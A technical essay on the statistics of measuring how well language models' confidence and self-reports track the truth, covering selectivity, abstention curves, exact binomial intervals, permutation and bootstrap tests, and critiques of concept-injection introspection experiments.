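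Many self-report experiments have low sensitivity. Without bias, a selectivity of 0.2 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, and Guggenmos excluded participants at or below that level. Even among the participants he kept, who had at least 400 trials each, 2.4% had a negative ratio and 4% had a ratio above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022) found that response caution also affects the M-ratio, which changes when people trade speed against accuracy. It proposes a replacement measure that takes the course of the decision into account. A model that reasons for a variable time before answering might make the same trade, though one that answers in a single step does not.

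*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) reports the broadest test so far, covering 17 measures. Using existing data from people, Rahnev lowered a few confidence ratings on correct trials and raised a few on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as a valid measure should. In one dataset, changing 6% of the trials this way lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72. But many of the measures depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people returned for another session.

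Rahnev also measured how easily a small loss of information can be detected against the normal fluctuation of the scores. When he corrupted 2% of the ratings, the scores dropped on average by about one standard deviation in blocks of 400 trials, but by only a third of one in blocks of 50.

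## Telling a real change from noise with few cases

In the twenty-case example, selectivity rose from 0.30 with all cases to 0.75 when the experimenter kept the most confident 40% of each kind. Only eight cases remained, so the rise could easily be luck. An experiment with a few dozen present cases and as many absent ones has the same problem along much of its curve.

### How far chance moves the curve

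Call the present cases and the absent cases the two arms of the experiment, with n₁ and n₀ cases left at some coverage. If the cases are independent, the standard error of S is

SE(S) = √[H(1 − H)/n₁ + F(1 − F)/n₀]

About 95% of repeated experiments would give an S within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The table applies this to two models that start with 40 cases per arm. The first has no information and answers "yes" half the time. The second is the unbiased bell-curve model with d′ = 1.

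| Coverage | Cases left per arm | Uninformative model: S | Model with d′ = 1: S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40 | 0 ± 0.22 | 0.38 ± 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0 ± 0.31 | 0.59 ± 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0 ± 0.49 | 0.74 ± 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0 ± 0.69 | 0.81 ± 0.41 |

Even with all 80 cases, the uninformative model will often have a measured selectivity of 0.1 or 0.2 above or below zero. With eight cases left per arm, a selectivity of 0.4 is not unusual. The noise grows more slowly for the informative model because H(1 − H) shrinks as H approaches 1. But its last two ranges extend above 1, and selectivity cannot exceed 1, so the formula is not valid there.

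### Cells with few errors or none

The formula treats H and F as normally distributed. This works tolerably well when each arm still contains several correct and several wrong reports, but it fails at the left-hand end of a good curve, where no errors remain. With eight hits in eight present cases and no false alarms in eight absent ones, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, even though sixteen cases are too few to prove the model perfect.

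Two standard intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed share. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It is a little wider, and it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

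| Correct reports | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.65 to 1.10 | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.47 to 1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 20 of 20 | 1 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 33 of 33 | 1 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.89 to 1 |

To get an interval for S, statisticians often combine the Wilson limits for H and F (Newcombe's method). The lower limit is

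S − √[(H − lower limit of H)² + (upper limit of F − F)²]

and the upper limit follows by swapping "lower" and "upper" and changing the minus sign in front of the root to a plus. Eight hits in eight and no false alarms in eight give S = 1, with an interval from 0.54 to 1. With one miss and one false alarm, S drops to 0.75 and the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.90.

The bootstrap, which redraws cases from the data to imitate new experiments, doesn't solve this problem. If a cell contains no errors, every sample drawn from that cell will also contain none.

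A small set of answers with no errors can be weaker evidence of reliability than a larger set with a few. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks one of several fixed options and gives each a probability, on nine benchmarks about what other people know, believe or want. The analysis kept only the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90. On Hi-ToM, none of the kept answers was wrong, but there were only 33 of them out of 154, so by the Clopper-Pearson interval the true error rate could be as high as 10.6%. On ToMATO, 1.8% of about 650 kept answers were wrong. If those answers are independent, the true error rate there is unlikely to exceed about 3%.

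How precisely a curve measures reliability depends on the number of errors as well as the number of cases. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) decided in advance to require at least 30 wrong answers for tests of whether a probe could predict a model's errors. A test on 600 school maths problems, with up to four answers each, fell short because the model got 94% of its answers right, leaving only 21 wrong ones in the held-out test data.

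### Points on one curve share their cases

On an abstention curve, the difference between the values of S at two coverages is less noisy than their separate error bars suggest. The cases kept at half coverage are also half of the cases at full coverage, so the two values tend to err in the same direction. Checking whether the error bars overlap, as readers often do, is therefore the wrong test for a rise.

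For the model with d′ = 1 and 40 cases per arm, selectivity rises by 0.20 as coverage falls from full to half. The standard error of this rise is 0.10, so the rise is about 2.0 standard errors from zero, even though the two error bars in the table overlap heavily. Treating the two points as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.16 and put the rise only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

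The simplest way to get this right is to compare kept cases with dropped ones, which share nothing and whose difference determines the movement of the curve. The standard error is then

√[SE(kept)² + SE(dropped)²]

In this example, the expected selectivity is 0.59 in the kept half and 0.18 in the dropped half. The difference of 0.41 has a standard error of 0.20.

With 40 cases per arm, the rise is about two standard errors, which is right at the conventional 5% significance threshold, so only about 52% of experiments would detect it. Detecting it in 80% of experiments takes about 77 cases per arm. A flat-looking curve from 40 cases per arm is therefore poor evidence that the model's confidence is useless.

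Statistically significant results tend to overestimate the difference between kept and dropped cases. Here, the observed difference must exceed 0.39 to count as significant. The differences that meet this threshold would average about 0.56, over a third more than the true difference of 0.41.

The choice of coverage affects these odds somewhat. Comparing the top 30% with the rest gives a 58% chance of detection, but comparing the top 70% with the rest gives only 39%, because the dropped group is then small and its selectivity is hard to measure. (These figures rely on the normal approximation, so they are rough for groups as small as twelve per arm.)

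### A shuffle test by hand

A shuffle test, also called a permutation test, doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, shuffling the confidences among the cases should make no systematic difference to the result. The experimenter shuffles them many times and counts how often the shuffled confidences do at least as well as the model's original ones.

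1. Choose a statistic in advance, such as the selectivity of the most confident half of each arm.
2. Compute it for the real data.
3. Shuffle the sizes of the gaps among the present cases, then separately among the absent cases. Every case keeps its truth and its report.
4. Compute the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Count the shuffles that did at least as well as the real data, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value.

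Shuffling within each arm leaves H and F at full coverage unchanged and preserves any tendency for present cases to have larger gaps than absent ones. Shuffling across the arms would remove that tendency, so a change in the mix of cases could be mistaken for a link between confidence and correctness.

We can count every possible shuffle of the twenty cases from the earlier section. At 40% coverage, S is 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75. Over all twenty cases, the model has seven hits in ten present cases and four false alarms in ten absent ones.

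There are 210 ways to pick four present cases out of ten and 210 ways to pick four absent ones, which makes 44,100 equally likely combinations. Chance does as well or better in two ways:

- Four hits with at most one false alarm. There are 35 ways to pick four hits, and 95 ways to pick four absent cases with no more than one false alarm, so 3,325 combinations.
- Three hits with no false alarm. There are 105 ways to pick the present cases and 15 to pick the absent ones, so 1,575 combinations.

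The total is 4,900, and 4,900/44,100 = 0.11. If confidence were irrelevant, one experiment in nine would show a rise at least this large, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.75 is weak evidence that confidence tracks correctness.

A model with an answer bias and no information would violate one assumption of the test. If it leans towards "yes", its "yes" reports have larger gaps in both arms. But its S is still centred on zero at every coverage, so the test works approximately.

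### Choosing the coverage after seeing the curve

The same counting gives a p-value at every other coverage.

| Coverage | S, equal fractions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The p-values range from 0.08 to 0.58 for one set of reports. The perfect selectivity at 10% coverage is among the least convincing points because it rests on two cases. An experimenter who looked at the curve first would probably report the result at 70% or 40% coverage, and a reader who saw only that result would not know about the alternatives.

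The cleanest remedy is to fix one coverage before collecting data. Half is a sensible default because it leaves a reasonable number of cases in both groups. A summary of the whole ranking, such as the AUROC of confidence for correctness, avoids having to choose a coverage. The twenty cases give 45 pairs of a correct and a wrong report from the same arm, and the correct report has the larger gap in 33 of them. The count is at least 33 in 1,528 of the 25,200 arrangements possible by chance, so the p-value is 0.06. This is lower than the p-value at any single coverage because the count uses the order of all twenty cases. For the model with d′ = 1 and 40 cases per arm, a test of this kind would detect the link between confidence and correctness about 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the median split.

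If the shape of the curve matters, the experimenter can draw a band that holds over the whole of it:

1. Shuffle the confidences within each arm a few thousand times and compute the full curve each time.
2. At each coverage, find the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled curves.
3. For each shuffled curve, find its largest distance from the mean, in standard deviations, at any coverage.
4. Take the value that 95% of these largest distances stay below, and use it as the half-width of the band, in standard deviations, at every coverage.

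If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the real curve leaves this band at one or more coverages in only 5% of experiments. With ten coverages, the band's half-width will lie between 1.96 standard deviations, the value for a single point, and 2.81, the value from a simple correction for ten separate tests. It is below 2.81 because neighbouring points share most of their cases. The twenty-case curve would stay inside such a band, since none of its points reaches a p-value of 0.05 even when tested alone.

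Someone who wants to use the model has a similar problem when choosing a cutoff from the curve. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method for factual questions where a language model states its confidence in each answer and the user wants to keep the error rate of the accepted answers below a target. They point out that ordinary error bars around the curve don't protect a user who scans many cutoffs and picks the best-looking one, because that cutoff may look best partly because it happened to have few errors.

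Their method fixes a grid of 101 cutoffs before looking at the data. At each cutoff it computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the error rate, allowing a failure chance of 0.05/101 instead of 0.05. All 101 limits then hold at once with at least 95% probability, so the user may pick any cutoff whose limit is below the target, naturally the one that accepts the most answers. The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the test questions.

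Zong and colleagues set the cutoffs for GPT-5 mini using a fifth of their questions and tested them on the rest. With one version of their prompt and a target error rate of 30%, the cutoff accepted 43% of the answers, and 24% of those were wrong. With a target of 20%, it accepted 20% of the answers, and 13% of those were wrong. No cutoff qualified for a target of 10%, so the rule rejected every answer. The actual error rates were well below the targets because the method sets cutoffs conservatively.

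Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results raises the upper limit on the error rate, by an amount that is easy to calculate for a cell with no errors. Suppose 33 kept answers are all correct. If the cutoff was the only candidate, the one-sided upper limit is 9%. If the user picked it from five candidates, the limit is 13%, and from 101 candidates it is 21%. Certifying an error rate below 10% takes 29 error-free answers at a single fixed cutoff but 73 when choosing from all 101 candidates. In a small experiment, a short list of coverages is therefore much better than a fine grid. Selectivity would also require splitting the 5% between H and F.

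Zong and colleagues also tried a less cautious rule. It starts from each of ten preset cutoffs and moves towards more permissive ones, stopping at the first that fails. For the 20% target, this raised the share of accepted answers from 19.7% to 23.2% with one prompt. With another prompt, it certified no cutoff, whereas the original method had accepted 16% of answers.

A cutoff also needs to be rechecked when the task changes. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, a cutoff of 0.90 kept about 47% of the answers on both ToMATO and SimpleToM, but 1.8% of the kept answers were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% were wrong on SimpleToM.

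### Stopping early and other hidden choices

Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results can also spoil a test. An experimenter who injects concepts one after another may check the results after every hundred trials and stop once they look convincing. With five such checks, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this for experiments that alter a network's internal values. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of trials, that all contain the truth together with a probability of 95%. The experimenter may then look as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants. For the average of scores between 0 and 1 over n independent trials, the simplest version has a half-width of

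√[ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)], with δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²)

This works by dividing the permitted 5% among all possible stopping points. After 80 trials the half-width is 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the same kind of interval with a fixed number of trials. Both intervals are wide because the formula assumes that scores vary as much as possible. Asiaee also describes sequences that adapt to the observed variability, which needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in the paper's experiments. If the budget is known, though, fixing the number of trials and checking the result once is simpler.

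Accidental choices in the code can determine whether a result counts as significant. In one analysis, Kirin measured how much a probe on a model's hidden states improved predictions of the model's errors over using facts about the question alone. The code did not specify how to break ties when dividing the questions into groups for training and testing. Over 31 random ways of breaking them, the gain in AUROC varied only from 0.052 to 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in just 16. It would therefore be a mistake to base an argument on whether such an interval includes zero.

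### What the area adds

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is another summary that an experimenter can fix in advance, but it is hard to estimate from few cases. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* treats the area from a sample as an estimate of the area for an unlimited supply of cases. In that limit, an error on a case whose confidence exceeds a share G of all others has the weight

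−ln(1 − G)

A case in the middle has a weight of 0.69, and a case at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The experimenter doesn't know a case's true percentile and has to infer it from the case's rank. The resulting weights are least certain for the most confident cases, where errors count most. With 40 cases, the most confident one gets a weight of 4.3 with a standard error of about 1.3, while a case in the middle gets 0.68 with a standard error of about 0.15.

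The paper proves that the usual estimate is slightly biased but converges to the true area, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n). At that rate, halving the error of a 40-case estimate would take about 240 cases, compared with 160 for an ordinary average, whose error shrinks as 1/√n. The experiments split large test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 and compared each batch's area with the area for the full set. The error of the usual estimate fell steadily as the batches grew. SELE, a coarse lower bound on the area, sometimes became less accurate with more data.

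### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models, or two measures of confidence, face the same items, some items will be hard for both. A paired bootstrap uses this overlap:

1. Draw present items at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, then do the same for absent items.
2. For each drawn item, take the reports and gaps of both models. An item drawn twice counts twice.
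3. Sort each model's cases again and rebuild both curves.
4. Record the difference between the curves at the coverage fixed in advance, or the difference in area.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Kirin used this method on Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin compared two rankings for deciding which of the model's answers to logic puzzles to keep. One used surface features of the answer, such as its length and the probability of its tokens. The other added a probe of the model's hidden states up to the line where it gives its final answer.

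At 70% coverage, the answers kept with the probe were 92.6% correct, compared with 88.4% without it. Each ranking kept about 430 of the 614 test answers, so the difference is about 18 errors. At 95% coverage the difference was within the noise, as expected, because each ranking drops only about 31 answers and the kept sets are nearly identical.

The interval excluded zero at seven of the ten coverages that Kirin recorded, but using the area under the curve avoids having to pick one coverage. The area rose by 0.029 (interval 0.014 to 0.046). Between 50% and 100% coverage, the range a user would more likely need, it rose by 0.012 (0.005 to 0.021).

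An improvement in abstention over a weak baseline may disappear against a stronger one. Kirin later tested a different probe, which reads only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. The new baseline used the agreement among several finished answers to the same question, along with their length, token probabilities and facts about the question. Adding the early probe to this baseline changed the area under the risk-coverage curve by −0.0004, with an interval from −0.0014 to 0.0005, where negative values are improvements. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since both the probe and the baseline changed.

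Step 2 of the bootstrap is easy to get wrong. While comparing two versions of Ouro, Kirin found that the original script had sorted each version's roughly 2,000 resampled results before subtracting one list from the other. Sorting matches the lowest result of one version with the lowest of the other, as if the two always rose and fell together. The difference between the versions was 0.149, and the faulty interval ran from 0.104 to 0.191. The correct interval ran from 0.023 to 0.269, nearly three times as wide.

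### When trials repeat a concept or a prompt

All the formulas so far assume independent cases, but injection experiments often use each concept several times, at different strengths or with different prompts. Singh and colleagues found that detection rates vary widely between concepts, so trials with the same concept will tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose 40 present cases come from ten concepts with four trials each, and trials with the same concept have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent trials, so the 40 cases carry as much information as 16 independent ones. If the absent cases had the same structure, the range for the uninformative model at full coverage would grow from ±0.22 to ±0.35.

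The remedy is to resample whole concepts. Each time the bootstrap draws a concept, it includes all of that concept's trials in both arms and the reports of every model being compared. If both concepts and prompts repeat, the experimenter should at least resample whichever has fewer distinct values. Kirin likewise resampled questions, because the 614 answers came from 201 questions with several answers each.

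The upper limit of about 3% for the error rate in the ToMATO result is probably too low, because the 1,396 questions come from only 40 families, and questions within a family share a story or a source. Rerunning an identical prompt with the same injection adds no information, since the model would produce the same logits.

### Why comparing changes takes far more cases

Showing that one model's curve rises more than another's requires testing the difference between the two rises. Experimenters often show only that the first rise is significant and the second is not, which doesn't establish that the rises differ. Suppose that, with 40 cases per arm for each model, selectivity is higher in the kept half than in the dropped half by 0.41 ± 0.39 for model A and by 0.20 ± 0.40 for model B. Only A's range excludes zero, but the difference between the two differences is 0.21 ± 0.56, so the data hardly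 distinguish the models.

Detecting A's rise with 80% power needs 77 cases per arm, but detecting that it is larger than B's would need about 600 per arm for each model. The difference between the two rises is about half as large as A's rise, which quadruples the number of cases needed. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another also roughly doubles the variance, which doubles the number again.

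Pairing helps if the two models' rises depend on the same items. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimated rises, the number needed falls to about 300. That is still far more than most injection experiments could reach by adding a few concepts. Ceiling effects or a difference in bias could also make one model's rise larger even when neither model is better at judging its reports.

### Claiming that nothing changed

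A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to find a difference. To claim that there is none, or none worth caring about, the experimenter needs an equivalence test:

1. Fix in advance the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin.
2. Compute a 90% interval for the difference. (It is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)
3. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

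Suppose a difference of 0.2 in selectivity between kept and dropped cases would matter. With 40 cases per arm and an uninformative model, the 90% interval extends about 0.37 to each side, so even an observed difference of zero would not support a claim that the curve is flat. To have an 80% chance of supporting that claim when it is true, the experimenter needs about 430 cases per arm.

The comparison in Moon could tempt a reader to call two ways of choosing questions equivalent. The twelve small models decided for themselves which of 500 trivia questions to answer, under a prompt that made them abstain on most. Moon compared the questions they chose with an equal number picked by P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Matching the numbers keeps coverage the same, so neither method gains by answering fewer questions.

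| Stated threshold | Answers kept, average per model | Accuracy, model's own choice | Accuracy, highest P(True) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 0.849 | 0.887 | +0.038 (−0.047 to +0.108) |
| 0.75 | 45 | 0.853 | 0.873 | +0.020 (−0.059 to +0.086) |
| 0.9 | 41 | 0.847 | 0.869 | +0.021 (−0.056 to +0.100) |

Both methods did far better than picking questions at random, which would give 0.47. But all three intervals for the difference include both zero and advantages of eight percentage points or more for P(True), so we can't tell from these data whether P(True) selects answers better than the models do themselves. Averaging over twelve models didn't narrow the intervals much, because all twelve answered the same 500 questions.

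Moon compared a threshold on P(True) with the models' own choices about when to answer. Each method scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and the stated threshold for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.75, the difference was 0.004, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.010. The interval included zero, but Moon declined to call the methods equivalent because 0.010 is nearly as large as the P(True) threshold's 0.012 advantage over never answering. At 0.9, the interval excluded zero, but regrading about three replies per model would have erased the difference. Counting how many labels would have to change to erase a difference is a useful check on any result near the left-hand end of a curve.

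A null result can also be informative. For the main hypotheses, Moon decided in advance how small an effect had to be to count as absent. Abstention barely changed when the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. To count this as no increase, Moon required the upper limit of the interval for the increase to be below three percentage points. The interval ran from −1.2 to −0.4 points, so even a one-point increase is unlikely for these models and questions.

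## What experiments on self-reports show about confidence

A brief literature search found no study that plots the selectivity of self-reports against coverage. The nearest match, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), gave 20 models 524 questions each and recorded whether they kept or withdrew each answer and whether they would bet on it. It plots the accuracy of the retained answers from full coverage down to 10%, but the questions are ordinary tasks rather than self-reports. The two choices also give only four levels of confidence, so most answers tie.

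Experiments on self-reports usually give hit rates, AUROCs or shifts in the logit gap, which often indicate the abstention curve's rough shape. In two visual tasks, Kumaran and colleagues found that the logit gap separated right from wrong judgements with AUROCs of 0.958 and 0.815. Ferrara's highest AUROC for self-reports, which doesn't measure what it seems to, was lower, at 0.647.

### Eight models asked whether something changed

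Ferrara gave questions from twelve benchmarks to eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and altered something inside each model while it processed them. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed, and followed up by asking how sure it was, where the change occurred and what kind it was.

The design includes two controls besides shams. One is a random perturbation meant to disturb the model's next-word predictions as much as the real intervention does, so that a model can't score well just by noticing general damage. This matching worked for Qwen2.5-7B but overshot by about 40% for Mistral 7B, and for the other six models Ferrara fixed only the size of the perturbation. The other control is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text.

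The largest set of trials had 11,216 pairs, each with an intervention and a sham, and the reports separated the two with an AUROC of 0.5007. For plain yes-or-no reports, the AUROC equals (1 + S)/2, where S is the selectivity, so the selectivity was 0.0014, or about 16 more "yes" reports for the interventions than for the shams. An equivalence test put the AUROC less than 0.15 percentage points above chance, which corresponds to a selectivity below 0.003.

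This tight bound comes from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. The comparison of all eight models had 508 usable pairs, and two of the models contributed only 10 and 12. Its pooled d′ was 0.00, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

Mistral's results show how easily a small sample can suggest detection. Its d′ was 0.538 after 68 pairs and 0.370 after 74, but only 0.022 over its 3,646 pairs in the larger set. The first figure fits 66 "yes" reports after interventions and 62 after shams, and the second fits 70 and 66, so the whole effect in each case is a difference of four reports. Selectivity barely changed between the two small samples, from 0.059 to 0.054, and its 95% range extends about 0.09 to either side. The drop in d′ from 0.538 to 0.370 looks large because d′ magnifies small differences between rates close to 0 or 1.

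Gemma 2 9B had a d′ of 0.531 over 88 pairs. This is weak evidence of a real effect, because two "yes" reports after interventions and none after shams would give the same value when Ferrara replaces the rate of zero with half a report. For samples this small, the raw counts are more informative than d′.

The random perturbations complicate Ferrara's conclusion that no model can tell whether something altered its computation. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 38% of trials with a random perturbation, but in about 7% with the targeted intervention and 5% with a sham. Seven of the eight models answered "yes" more often after the random perturbation than after the targeted one. Ferrara takes this to mean that the reports respond to disturbance in general.

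But a random perturbation also changes the computation, so "yes" is the correct answer to the question the model was asked. If these trials count as cases where an alteration is present, GLM-4 has a selectivity of about 0.33. The perturbation may only have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which researchers could test with unrelated control questions. Until they do, the null result is convincing for the targeted interventions but not for every alteration.

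### Confidence that predicts correctness at zero selectivity

Ferrara also tested whether a model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, predicted whether its report was correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.647, with an interval from 0.577 to 0.719 over 190 reports. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to carry some information about which of its self-reports are correct.

However, Qwen answered "no change" in all 94 intervention trials and all 96 shams. Its reports were therefore right on every sham and wrong on every intervention, so the AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates shams from interventions. As Ferrara points out, stated confidence was lower after an intervention, averaging 0.620 compared with 0.858 after a sham.

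H and F are both zero at every cutoff, so the abstention curve for selectivity is flat at zero. Accuracy still rises as coverage falls, because the most confident reports come mostly from shams. The next table shows this for an AUROC of 0.647, assuming bell-shaped confidences and equal numbers of interventions and shams. In the last column, low confidence counts as a report of "changed", and the distance from the cutoff is the new confidence.

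| Coverage | Accuracy of "no change" | S of the reports | S if low confidence counts as "changed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.45 |

A user who kept only the confident reports would get "no change" every time, with fewer interventions among the remaining cases. The last column contains usable information, but only for someone who ignores the model's answer and reads its confidence instead. (The cutoff would need to come from separate trials.)

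Ferrara concludes that the signal affects a graded quantity but not the answer. That is plausible, but the intervention might instead lower the model's confidence about everything. Asking for its confidence on unrelated questions, such as the capital of France, during the same intervention would distinguish these explanations.

The interval is probably too narrow as well. The 96 shams come from 24 benchmark questions, each run with two random seeds and two settings for when the intervention stops. The models always chose the most likely token, so the four shams for each question should be identical. If the intervention trials repeat in the same way, the interval should be about twice as wide, roughly 0.51 to 0.79. Ferrara treats this result as established even though it was the largest of eight, and with the wider interval it would not be statistically significant after correcting for selecting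 the largest. GLM-4 had the second-largest AUROC, 0.587, which Ferrara calls only suggestive.

### Replies that can't be scored

In a further set of trials with three models, Ferrara could not extract an answer from 11.1% of replies after shams, 14.1% after random perturbations and 14.4% after interventions. Dropping these replies removes a larger share of intervention trials than of sham trials, so the remaining trials are not a random sample.

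Counting unreadable replies as "no" still leaves a problem, because S then depends on how often each arm produces them. Suppose a model says "yes" in 90% of its readable replies in both arms, but 20% of its replies are unreadable after an injection and 10% after a sham. Dropping the unreadable replies gives an S of 0, while counting them as "no" gives an H of 0.72, an F of 0.81 and an S of −0.09. In Ferrara's largest set of trials, this choice moved d′ from +0.004 to −0.122.

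The effect of counting missing replies as "no" depends on which answer the model usually gives. In the three-model set, Mistral, which nearly always says "yes", had missing replies on 6.7 percentage points more of its intervention trials than its sham trials, and its d′ fell by 0.250. For Qwen2.5-7B the gap was 2.7 points, and d′ fell by only 0.0004. Ferrara attributes the difference to how many replies were lost, but Qwen's d′ would have barely changed even with a larger loss, because Qwen always says "no".

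An unreadable reply works like an abstention that the experimenter didn't choose. A curve drawn from the readable replies in this set starts at about 86% coverage for the interventions and 89% for the shams, even if its axis is labeled 100%. The logit gap between "yes" and "no" where the answer should begin can be measured for every trial, but the combined probability of the two words may be too low for the gap to mean much. The experimenter's token limit also caused some of the missing replies, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B often reached 512 tokens while still reasoning.

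### A push towards "yes" on every question

Hahami and colleagues found that injections into Llama 3.1 8B moved the logit gap by nearly the same amount when they asked the model about an injected thought as when they asked control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of eight layers and five strengths, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The strongest injection at the first layer moved the gap by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the control questions.

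Without the control questions, the same data seem to show excellent detection. Hahami and colleagues got an accuracy of 97.3% in that condition after subtracting the average gap without an injection. The 4,000 runs behind their accuracy figures all seem to contain an injection, so 97.3% is a hit rate. Under this baseline, about half of the shams would be false alarms, so S would be about 0.47.

A better baseline would make the artefact look more convincing. If the gaps are normally distributed with equal spread, a hit rate of 97.3% implies a d′ of about 1.9. With zero halfway between the two kinds of case, S would be 0.67 at full coverage and 0.91 at half coverage. The control questions would produce a similar curve if "yes, humans can breathe underwater" were counted as a detection. A rising bias-corrected curve is therefore evidence of detection only if the curve for the control questions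 stays flat.

The shift could also be shrinkage, if the injection raises the entropy of the model's answers. But proportional shrinkage would move large gaps more than small ones, so the two questions would shift equally only if their initial gaps were similar. Shrinkage also can't explain why the average shift was slightly negative from layer 8 onwards, making "no" more likely. A push that applies to all questions fits better, although none of the control questions had the answer "yes".

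The close agreement between the two questions is surprising, because a perturbation rarely changes the answers to unrelated questions so similarly. Hahami and colleagues report the correlation again in a second paper, but with the same model, layers and strengths, so this is not an independent replication.

Hahami and colleagues found that the model could locate injected concepts and compare their strength, but only when the injections were in early layers. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A general push towards answering "yes" can't produce either result.

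Hahami and colleagues trace this to the attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. After an injection at layer 2, attention in all 32 heads of the next layer increased most toward the injected sentence. Later layers gradually turned this into an answer, while the perturbation faded. They acknowledge that noticing an anomaly this way requires no special mechanism for introspection.

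These tasks can't measure selectivity because they have no cases without an injected thought, and in the ten-sentence task the prompt already begins the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". Plotting accuracy against coverage, with the gap in score between the top two sentence numbers as confidence, would still show whether the model is more accurate when its choice is clearer.

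### Detection that survives control questions

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a different pattern in an experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in which the injection ended before the question began. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, which is the selectivity of 0.39 calculated in an earlier section.

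On factual questions with obvious answers, injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large shift in the logit gap can barely change the probability when the answer is obvious. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4. If a control question starts with a gap of −12, the same shift raises the probability only to 0.05%.

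The ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better test. A push of 4.4 would raise a probability of 50% to nearly 99%, but the average change was at most 8 points. There were only six questions, though, and some could have started near 0% or 100% without the average showing it. Shrinkage doesn't fit the results either. To explain the detection result, it would have to remove about 90% of the gap, which would lower a factual "yes" with a gap of 8 to about 69%, but the actual answers barely moved.

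The most troubling results come from four control questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections raised the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than on the detection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that injection may interact with uncertainty. If so, the model could say "yes" more often on any question where it only weakly favors "no", possibly including the question about injected thoughts. Control questions with the same logit gap before injection as the detection question would test this.

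Detection also depended heavily on the prompt and the model:

| Model | What the question describes | Added text | Balanced accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | An injected thought | None | 50.1% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | A concept that seems salient | Meaningless Latin filler | 84% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | An injected thought | Document on introspection | 88.6% | 0.77 |
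| Llama 3.3 70B | An injected thought | None | 75.2% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | An injected thought | Document on introspection | 37.9% | −0.24 |

In the last row, the document made Llama say "yes" 97% of the time without an injection and less often with one. The second row may not involve noticing an injection, because a concept's lingering effect could itself make it seem salient.

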